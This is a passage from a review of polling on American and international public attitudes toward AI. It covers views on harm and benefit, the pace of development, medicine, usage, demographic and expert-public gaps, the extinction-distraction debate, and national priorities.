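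Most people still chose harm when Quinnipiac gave them only two options, so optimists are not a majority even if people who choose a middle answer lean towards optimism. Roser reached the same conclusion from five probability-sample surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. More people were negative than positive in every survey, whether or not they could choose a middle answer. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed earlier studies, up to 2023, and found the evidence mixed, though they thought it might lean somewhat towards concern.

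### Should AI move faster?

Unlike techno-optimists, who can be happy with any speed, boosters want AI built faster. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% said the speed was about right (Ortutay and Sanders).

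Other polls found even fewer people who want AI to advance faster. In February, 2% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 2% in early May and 1% a few weeks later.

Pew's answer options probably explain much of the gap between its 2% and AP-NORC's 8%. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while 99% of AP-NORC's respondents chose one of the three speeds. The share who said "too quickly" was almost identical in the two polls, at 63% and 64%. If opinion didn't change between February and September, people without a firm view must mostly have chosen one of AP-NORC's other two answers. Someone who picks "too slowly" only because there is no "not sure" option is hardly an enthusiast, so 8% is better read as an upper limit.

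The question could also miss some enthusiasts. AI was advancing very quickly in September 2026, so someone who opposes any slowdown might well have said the speed was about right. Adding the 27% who gave that answer to the 8% who said AI was moving too slowly gives 35% who don't think it is moving too fast. That is the broadest possible count of people who don't want a slowdown, and it must include many who have never been bothered by the speed.

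AI boosters expect great good from AI and also want few restraints on it, and few people hold both views. In the spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 8% said the government had done too much to regulate AI, and 65% said too little. Among the 7% who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% wanted more regulation and 53% thought the amount was about right. That leaves about 4% of this group, or about four of the 1,330 people surveyed, who thought the government was regulating AI too much.

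In Annenberg's detailed results, 14% of people who had not used AI in the past month said "too much", compared with only 5% of heavy users. People who don't use AI are the most pessimistic about it, so many who gave that answer can't have meant that the industry needs more freedom. Some may have thought the question was about whether the government was too involved with AI in general.

Probably no more than 1% or 2% of Americans are AI boosters in the full sense, meaning that they expect great benefits from AI and want it built faster and with fewer restraints. A typical national poll would include only about 10 to 20 of them, too few to describe as a group.

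### Medicine

Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, seven in the spring and six in the summer, medical research is the only one where most Americans are optimistic about AI's effect. For medical research and discoveries, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one, and optimists slightly outnumbered pessimists even among people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in the other 12 areas, with the smallest gap on the effectiveness of government services (31% to 24%) and the largest on personal privacy (69% to 6%).

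People are much less optimistic about AI in treatment. In a June 2026 survey reported in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), 37% expected AI in diagnosis and treatment to improve patients' health, 36% expected it to make health worse, and 26% expected little difference. These views had barely changed since 2022, although general concern about AI had risen sharply. More people were uncomfortable (60%) than comfortable (30%) with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment.

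Much of the reluctance is about AI working alone. Yam and colleagues found that 78% would accept AI as a translator for patients, but two thirds of them wanted a human to do a final review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims without a human, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both the tool and a human, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. This may be why so many people support using AI in research, since a drug that AI helps to discover still has to be tested in human trials and prescribed by a human doctor.

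Andreessen argues for developing AI quickly because he believes delays cause deaths. Most Americans share some of his hope that AI will improve medicine, but most also think AI is moving too fast, so that hope alone evidently isn't enough to make people want faster development.

### More use, less approval

Americans are using AI more, but their opinion of it has not improved. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although Pew changed its question in between. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of people using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%.

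Annenberg's two surveys are an exception. The share of respondents using AI almost every day dropped from 22% in spring 2026 to 16% in summer, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Students on holiday might explain some of the drop, but daily use also fell among people over 65.

Many users find chatbots helpful. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users see a productivity benefit. More than half of users also said chatbots helped keep them informed. Few adults reported benefits to their happiness or relationships. Only 8% said chatbots made them happier, and slightly more said chatbots hurt their relationships than helped them.

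People who use AI more also view it more favorably. In summer 2026, Annenberg asked people about AI's effect on the country and on particular areas, and the table shows their answers. The figures for medical research come from the spring survey.

| Expected effect of AI | Not used in past month | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the US: positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| On the US: negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
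| On medical research: positive | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| On education: positive | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| On jobs: negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| On privacy: negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Even heavy users, who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, were evenly divided about its effect on the country. The differences between the groups don't show that using AI makes people like it, because people who already like it have more reason to use it. YouGov found that 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected negative effects on society, and some of them may have avoided it for that reason.

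Even if using AI does change people's minds, and new users come to think like existing ones, the national share expecting a positive effect would rise by only half a point if a tenth of all adults went from no use to light use. If another tenth went from light to heavy use, it would rise by 1.5 points. The "more harm" share in Gallup's survey rose by 8 points in one year, so other causes could easily mask the effect of even a large increase in use.

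The bottom two rows of the table suggest another reason why use and disapproval can grow together. Heavy users are far more hopeful than other people about education and medical research, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Someone who finds that a chatbot writes good emails learns that it is useful, but that doesn't reassure her about what happens to her data. If a colleague used to be paid to write those emails, she may also become more worried about work.

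Many people use AI for information without trusting it much. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust what it told them most or almost all of the time. Gallup has found a similar pattern between countries, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West": people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

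## Does the public divide into doomers and boosters?

Most Americans are neither doomers nor boosters. They differ mainly in how worried they are about AI, and many who are worried are also hopeful. When researchers group people by their overall pattern of answers, they find a large, very alarmed group but no equally large enthusiastic one. Extinction ranks below job losses and misinformation among the harms people expect from AI.

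### Mixed feelings

Between a quarter and a half of respondents choose a middle answer when a poll on AI offers one. In an Elon University poll of 1,005 adults in July 2025, 41% expected that by 2035 AI would change "the essence of being human" about equally for better and for worse, while 25% expected changes mostly for the worse and 9% mostly for the better.

People who choose a middle answer may be indifferent or have mixed feelings, so separate questions about hope and fear are more informative. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% of adults were concerned about AI and 35% were excited about it, so at least 45% were concerned but not excited, and between 15% and 35% were both.

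People who say they know a lot about AI are more likely to be very concerned about it, and also more likely to be excited. Of the 14% who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned and 44% were at least somewhat excited, compared with 31% and 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This could mean either that informed people are more torn or that they are splitting into camps. Any split isn't clean, though, because 79% of the most knowledgeable were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 23% must have been both concerned and excited.

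Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews a chatbot conducted with Claude users in 159 countries, similarly concluded that "hope and alarm didn't divide people into camps". The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so the interviews can't show how common mixed feelings are among people who avoid AI.

Expectations about the economy are also mixed. In a survey of over 7,300 adults for Axios and CivicScience, people expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to add jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

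Attitudes also depend on what AI is doing. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found more support where people think AI adds to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and less where they think it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. The surveys and experiments it covered almost never asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Because that kind of AI is central to the dispute between doomers and boosters, most of this research could not have found the two camps even if they existed.

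### Sorting people by all their answers

Poll results reported one question at a time don't show whether the same people give all the worried answers. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for groups of people with similar answers among 5,255 adults whom Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. Of the nine questions they used, six measured concern about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses, and three covered excitement, trust and regulation.

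Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. Within a group, knowing one of a person's answers shouldn't help to predict the next. A computer then finds the group sizes and typical answers that make the real survey results most probable. The researchers have to decide how many groups there are, and they settled on four:

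| Group, as Rafe and colleagues named it | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six harms |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six harms; most distrust AI with important decisions |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Concern near the top of the scale |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread across the scale, with many "not too" or "not at all" concerned |

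Three of the groups, which together include almost 90% of adults, differ in how worried they are. The fourth comes closest to a booster camp, but only 44% of its members were more excited than concerned, and they make up under 5% of all adults. Pew found that 11% of the public was more excited than concerned in that survey, so more than half of those people must belong to the three more worried groups. Even among the Concerned Pragmatists, only 54% were more concerned than excited.

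The extremely alarmed 29% aren't necessarily doomers, since none of the nine questions mentions extinction or losing control of AI. Someone could be in this group because she fears for her privacy and her job. The method could also have missed a booster camp of 1% or 2%, because Rafe and colleagues required each group to hold at least 5% of the sample. They rejected a five-group version partly because its smallest group held 1.5%.

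A Swedish study, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), asked about losing control of AI and found an optimistic group, a sceptical or indifferent group of 11%, and an ambivalent group of 42%. About 65% of the ambivalent group expected an uncontrollable artificial superintelligence, and 70% expected mass unemployment. People can therefore share a central prediction of the doomers and still have mixed attitudes to AI.

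People don't seem to divide strongly over AI along the lines of their wider values, the way they do over abortion or immigration. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used World Values Survey data to sort 40,960 people in 24 countries into 11 profiles based on their values and social position, but not their opinion of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49% to 62% across the profiles. Even if respondents had been split evenly between the most and least favourable profiles, the profiles would have explained less than 2% of the variation in opinion.

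The make-up of the profiles changed considerably when Flanders and Nungsari altered the settings of their analysis, so the exact range is uncertain. But in every country, whether people believed that science and technology make the world better predicted their opinion of AI. Flanders and Nungsari also cite research in which people's views on an issue line up with their other views once parties and other groups take sides on it. That process may have begun in the United States.

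### Age, sex, education, party and use

Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey of 1,397 adults allows a comparison of many groups on the same two questions.

| Group | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 28% | 78% | 38% |
| Independents | 42% | 80% | 34% |
| Democrats | 49% | 89% | 31% |
| Men | 32% | 73% | 40% |
| Women | 44% | 87% | 31% |
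| Four-year college degree | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| No four-year degree | 38% | 77% | 31% |
| Generation Z (born 1997–2008) | 35% | 78% | 35% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 39% | 81% | 41% |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 36% | 79% | 36% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 39% | 82% | 34% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 31% | 72% | 20% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 31% | 76% | 52% |

No group in the table looks like a camp of boosters. Most people in the richest households are excited about AI, but three quarters of them are also concerned. Graduates are more likely than other people to be excited and also more likely to be concerned. The small differences between most generations mean little, because the margin of error for a group a quarter of the sample's size is nearly 7 points.

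Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. Large majorities of both are concerned, but Democrats are 21 points more likely to be very concerned. The same pattern appears on jobs. Anthropic (2026), in a survey of 51,993 Americans from YouGov's online panel in late 2025, found that 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had at least some worry about AI taking jobs. A few months later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center counted only people who were somewhat or very worried and found a wider gap. Among people with jobs, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were that worried about losing work or hours to AI. Majorities of both parties also said the government had done too little to regulate AI (77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans).

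Rafe and colleagues report that earlier research found more concern about AI among conservatives, women, older people and those with less education. In Quinnipiac's poll, only the difference between women and men clearly remains.

Young adults have soured on AI especially fast. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show how far they moved in a year:

| Answer | Ages 18–29, 2025 | Ages 18–29, 2026 | All adults, 2025 | All adults, 2026 |
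|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% | 31% | 39% |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% | 31% | 27% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 62% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

The share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%. In 2024, only 27% of them thought AI did more harm than good. The same people answered all of these questions, so an unusual sample could have skewed all the figures. But separate research by Gallup with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures also found Generation Z growing more negative, so chance is a less likely explanation.

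Work may be part of the reason. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the Silent Generation, most of whom have retired. But Generation Z was no more likely than other adults to be very concerned about AI in general. Young people can apparently become more distrustful of business and more afraid for their prospects without worrying more about AI as a whole.

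In Anthropic's survey, people who use AI at work every day worried less than people who don't. Among the daily users, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all. And 46% of daily users worried about becoming dependent on AI, compared with 62% of those who never use it at work.

About 6% of Americans use AI daily both at work and at home. They were less worried than the public about every harm Anthropic listed, and less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public.

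### Which harms people fear most

Anthropic gave its respondents 20 possible harms and asked which ones concerned them personally. Job losses worried the most people (64%), followed by dependence on AI that leaves people unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). More people worried about deliberate misuse, such as crime, surveillance and terrorism, than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic doesn't give a figure for AI going rogue, but it must lie between a quarter and a half, because Anthropic says that every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents and only three worried a majority.

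Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it sells AI, and it defined worry broadly, counting everyone who chose any of the top four points on a five-point scale. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* counted only people who were extremely or very concerned, and its ranking of concerns was different. In August 2024, 66% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 57% about weaker connection between people, 56% about job losses and 55% about biased decisions. Job losses may have risen in the ranking by late 2025, but the two surveys' scales are too different to establish that.

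In several surveys, people feared that AI would harm human abilities and relationships. Elon University asked about 12 human capacities, and for each one more people expected AI to do harm than good. The gap was widest for social and emotional intelligence, where 55% expected more harm and 9% more good. The split was 53% to 14% for willingness to think deeply and 49% to 11% for people's sense of controlling their own lives. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said in an interview with Wiblin that the public willingly uses AI for chores but fears it will erode core human abilities and prove uncontrollable.

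Dependence on AI is still mostly something people fear for the future. Anthropic found that only about a fifth of those who worried about it would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry.

None of these lists puts extinction directly beside jobs and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) offers the best comparison. Respondents thought AI much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than to cause immediate harm, but expected the impact to be about equal if either happened. The equal ratings are odd, because the end of humanity would be far worse than an immediate harm such as biased software. People may have discounted an outcome they found hard to imagine, or marked anything serious near the top of a ten-point scale.

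### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the public hears too much about extinction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that AI's real harms deserve the attention that goes to the end of humanity. A committee of the UK House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that the fears of rich countries unfairly get priority over harms already occurring in poorer ones.

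The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes that such talk has some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that this effect draws attention away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, rather than the fear causing the investment. Hype also doesn't necessarily stop people from dealing with biased software. The paper does acknowledge that technology executives could distract from present harms by opposing regulation while promoting self-regulation.

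Hoes and Gilardi tested a simpler version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. To keep the writing style the same across topics, they used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

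Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the result just missed the usual standard of significance. The same people also rated immediate harms as slightly more likely, but the evidence for this was much weaker. The third experiment was larger, with 4,800 people, and estimated a rise of 0.11 points in the impact rating. The margin of error was roughly 0.3, so any fall was probably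 less than 0.2 points. This is good evidence against a large effect on individual readers.

The experiments measured reactions to a handful of headlines among people who had signed up for paid studies on Prolific. By 2024, even participants who read nothing in the experiment had lived through a year of warnings about extinction, so comparing the groups can't show the effect of that earlier coverage. The experiments also didn't test whether an effect would build up over months of reading.

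Hoes and Gilardi also base their conclusion on ratings, so Marlene, the invented respondent, could give both extinction and job losses 8 out of 10. But newspapers have limited space on their front pages, and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talk of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. To find out whether it does in practice, researchers would have to track what journalists cover and what politicians work on, and estimate what they would have done without the warnings.

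Some campaigners worry instead that talk of extinction has too little effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it hasn't produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the threat relates to their lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, and say their message tests support this. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, which gives them reason to look hard for messages that work, but also a stake in the strategy they recommend.

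### How the public differs from people in the field

In 2024 Pew Research Center asked the public and 1,013 AI experts in the United States many of the same questions. It found the experts among authors and speakers at 21 conferences.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
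| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about weaker human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts are far more hopeful than the public about what AI will do for the country and for themselves, but they see the same faults in the technology and trust companies barely more. 56% of experts, close to the share of the public, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts were gloomier than the public about one occupation, truck driving, where 62% expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of adults.

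Experts also disagree among themselves. In the expert sample, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a much wider gap than among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women did. Among experts at private firms, 39% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 60% of those at universities. Pew could not weight the expert sample because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the overall figures depend on who replied.

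The harms that worry specialists most are less personal than those that worry the public most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from several countries each chose, from 24 areas, the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), the concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). If the experts had chosen at random, each area would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choices had only modest support.

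The public and people in the field differ partly over fairness. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a small, mostly European survey of volunteers in which 31% of AI practitioners would let companies train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public.

The most recent comparison suggests that much of the rest of the gap is about how fast AI will improve. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030. More than half of staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026,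 and the two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff's own experience may explain some of their greater confidence in AI. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company, so the comparison can't separate what the staff learned at work from what they already believed.

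## Do people in other countries see AI the same way?

Americans, Australians and Canadians are among the people most worried about AI, as are Italians and Brazilians in at least one large survey. South Koreans and Indians are much less worried. Online polls also find a lot of enthusiasm in Asia, but they miss many poorer people. Countries differ less on how high a priority AI is. In Britain, only 2% or 3% of adults name AI or technology when asked for the country's main issues, and no country is known to rank it first.

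### One question in 25 countries

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries its question about excitement and concern over AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Interviewers spoke to people in person in ten of the countries, including India, Indonesia and Brazil, and by phone in most of the others, so the survey could include people who are rarely online. It did not cover China.

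| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Have heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 44% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 30% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 18% |
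| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 36% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

Excited people outnumbered concerned people only in Israel and South Korea. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned, compared with 15% of those 50 and over.

Indians seem relaxed about AI but not especially enthusiastic. The share who were enthusiastic, 16%, matches the median for all 25 countries, and about a quarter gave no answer. Only 46% had heard at least a little about AI, but 74% chose one of the three answers, so at least 28% described their feelings about a technology they did not report having heard of.

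People in richer countries have generally heard more about AI, but they aren't consistently more worried about it. About half of Germans have heard a lot about AI, and relatively few are mainly concerned. Brazilians have heard much less but are about as concerned as Americans.

The real gap between Americans and Britons may be slightly smaller than 11 points. Most Americans answered on a screen, while Britons spoke to an interviewer, and people sometimes give gloomier answers without an interviewer.

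### Are English speakers gloomier?

In several online surveys, people in rich English-speaking countries have the most negative views of AI. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that 62% of Britons said products and services that use AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries in the survey's 2026 edition. Only 29% of Britons said such products excited them, compared with an average of 51%. The British figure was 8 points lower than in 2025. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as countries anxious about AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) likewise found distrust of AI almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world.

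YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares views in nine countries in August 2025. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, between 25% and 28% expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, and between 31% and 36% expected the reverse. Spaniards were the most hopeful, with 49% expecting more benefits. The countries differed most on job security. In Britain, the share who thought AI had harmed it exceeded the share who thought AI had helped by 56 percentage points, while those who thought AI had helped led by 10 points in Spain and 6 in Italy.

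Pew's results divide less neatly by language. Italians were as concerned as Americans, and Greeks were nearly as concerned, while Britons and Spaniards were equally concerned. The questions differ, and an Italian can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited. But the language divide is clearest in polls of online panels, so it may partly reflect who joins them in each country.

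Random-sample surveys by the ONS, Britain's official statistics office, confirm that Britons have become more negative about AI (ONS 2026). In June 2026, 38% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 25% in August 2024, while 13% saw more benefits. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally rose from 14% in November 2023 to 27%, but the share who agreed barely changed, from 38% to 36%. Most of the new pessimists therefore seem to have had no firm view before. The ONS adjusted the definition of AI it showed respondents during this period, for example by adding self-driving vehicles, but that change seems too small to explain such a large shift.

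### How hopeful are poorer countries?

In Ipsos's 32-country survey, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports a similar divide, with half of people in emerging economies saying the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the most optimistic countries.

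Public First, the London firm that also ran Politico's poll, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to make society better, on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative.

Online samples probably exaggerate this divide. Almost everyone in a rich country can join an online panel, but panels in poorer countries over-represent educated people in cities. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and that people with less education are generally more concerned. So an online poll in India or Nigeria misses many of the people least likely to be excited.

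Pew's in-person interviews suggest how much this could matter. Brazilians, among the most hopeful in Public First's poll, answered Pew almost exactly as Americans did. Stanford counts Indonesians among the optimists, but in Pew's survey they were about as concerned as the median country and slightly less excited. Some of the difference must come from the questions, since Public First asked what AI would do to society and Pew asked how people felt. Still, the evidence for low concern in countries such as India and Nigeria is stronger than the evidence for high enthusiasm. Pew has no figure for China, so its interviews can't be used to check the optimism reported there.

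### Why countries differ

One explanation is economic. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that excitement about AI in 2025 seemed to go with a country's economic outlook. People whose lives have been improving may expect a new technology to continue the trend. But Gallup's research in 107 countries found that recent growth does not reliably predict how people see their economy. National wealth does not explain Pew's results either, since South Korea and the United States are both rich but lie at opposite ends of the table. It is also possible that expecting a lot from AI makes people more optimistic about the economy.

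Trust in government is a somewhat better supported explanation. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks, who were among the most concerned. Individuals who are more enthusiastic about AI are also generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country to do so, which fits Democrats' greater worry about AI. But trust can't be the whole explanation. 74% of Indonesians trust their country to regulate AI, far more than Americans, yet Indonesians are not meaningfully more excited about AI than Britons.

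Ipsos attributes American pessimism about AI to a wider distrust, including a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". That is plausible, but Ipsos would also need to show that this belief is less common or matters less elsewhere to explain why Americans differ from people in other countries.

Exposure to job loss explains less of the difference between countries than it first appears to. If it were the main cause, workers in the most pessimistic countries should be the most afraid of being replaced. Yet only 22% of Britons in Ipsos' survey feared that AI would replace them at work within five years, compared with an average of 35% across the 32 countries, and American workers were also less likely than average to expect this. Britons are much more pessimistic about the job market as a whole, with 56% expecting AI to make it worse and 14% expecting it to make it better.

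YouGov's nine-country study found a similar gap between worries about the present and the future. In every country, at least two thirds of workers weren't worried about AI's effect on their current job. When YouGov asked about future careers, 33% to 36% of people in the English-speaking countries were worried, compared with 21% to 28% in the others. Among adults under 30 in the English-speaking countries, 40% to 49% were worried. Fear about work may therefore contribute to the difference between countries, but that fear would be about the years ahead and other people's jobs.

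Some people may have seen less benefit from AI. In the Ipsos survey, 45% of British workers and 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with an average of 62% across the countries surveyed. That average includes the same samples from poorer countries, whose members are more educated than the general population there and so more likely to have office jobs where a chatbot helps.

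People in different countries may also use answer options differently. South Korea and Japan had the largest shares choosing Pew's middle answer, at 61% and 55%, which could reflect a habit of avoiding extremes as much as a view of AI. But countries still differed among people who took a side, with 58% of South Koreans excited, compared with 17% of Americans.

Ipsos's survey asks people whether AI products make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. Some countries score high on excitement and low on nervousness. A tendency to agree with statements could inflate excitement in some countries, but it can't explain this pattern because it would inflate nervousness too.

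### Extinction

People in other Western countries seem no more likely than Americans to regard AI as a leading threat to human survival. In a nine-country YouGov study, people chose up to three items from a list as "the most likely to cause human extinction". Depending on the country, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. No country, including Britain and Australia, exceeded the American figure of 16% for AI. English speakers are more pessimistic about AI in general, but they evidently aren't much more afraid that it will cause human extinction.

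As in the American results, respondents could choose no more than three dangers, so the figures miss some concern about AI. But someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible could still choose AI, because respondents only judged which dangers were most likely relative to one another.

British figures go back further, to 2016, when 5% of Britons chose robots or AI from YouGov's list. The share rose by 10 points in the year to 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), after ChatGPT and the extinction statement had made headlines. But when AI came up, 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs and society, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. YouGov asked this around the time of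 the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, when warnings about humanity's survival were widely reported.

Fear of losing control of AI extends beyond rich or English-speaking countries. Many respondents in Public First's 15-country poll described scenarios in which AI "takes control", although people can imagine that without expecting everyone to die.

### Is AI a political priority anywhere?

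Britain is an unusually good test case because two pollsters measured its priorities within a fortnight of each other in January 2026. Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026) asked 1,004 adults by telephone to name the most important issue facing Britain, then any other important ones. YouGov (2026) showed 2,121 adults a list of 16 issues and let them choose up to three. Ipsos' August figures come from its *Issues Index August 2026* (2026).

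| Issue | Ipsos, January: named unprompted | YouGov, January: up to three from a list | Ipsos, August: named unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 41% | 47% | 42% |
| The economy | 34% | 36% | 32% |
| Prices or the cost of living | 23% | 54% | 21% |
| Health | 24% | 26% | 20% |
| Defence and security | 24% | 24% | 11% |
| AI and technology | 2% | 5% | 3% |

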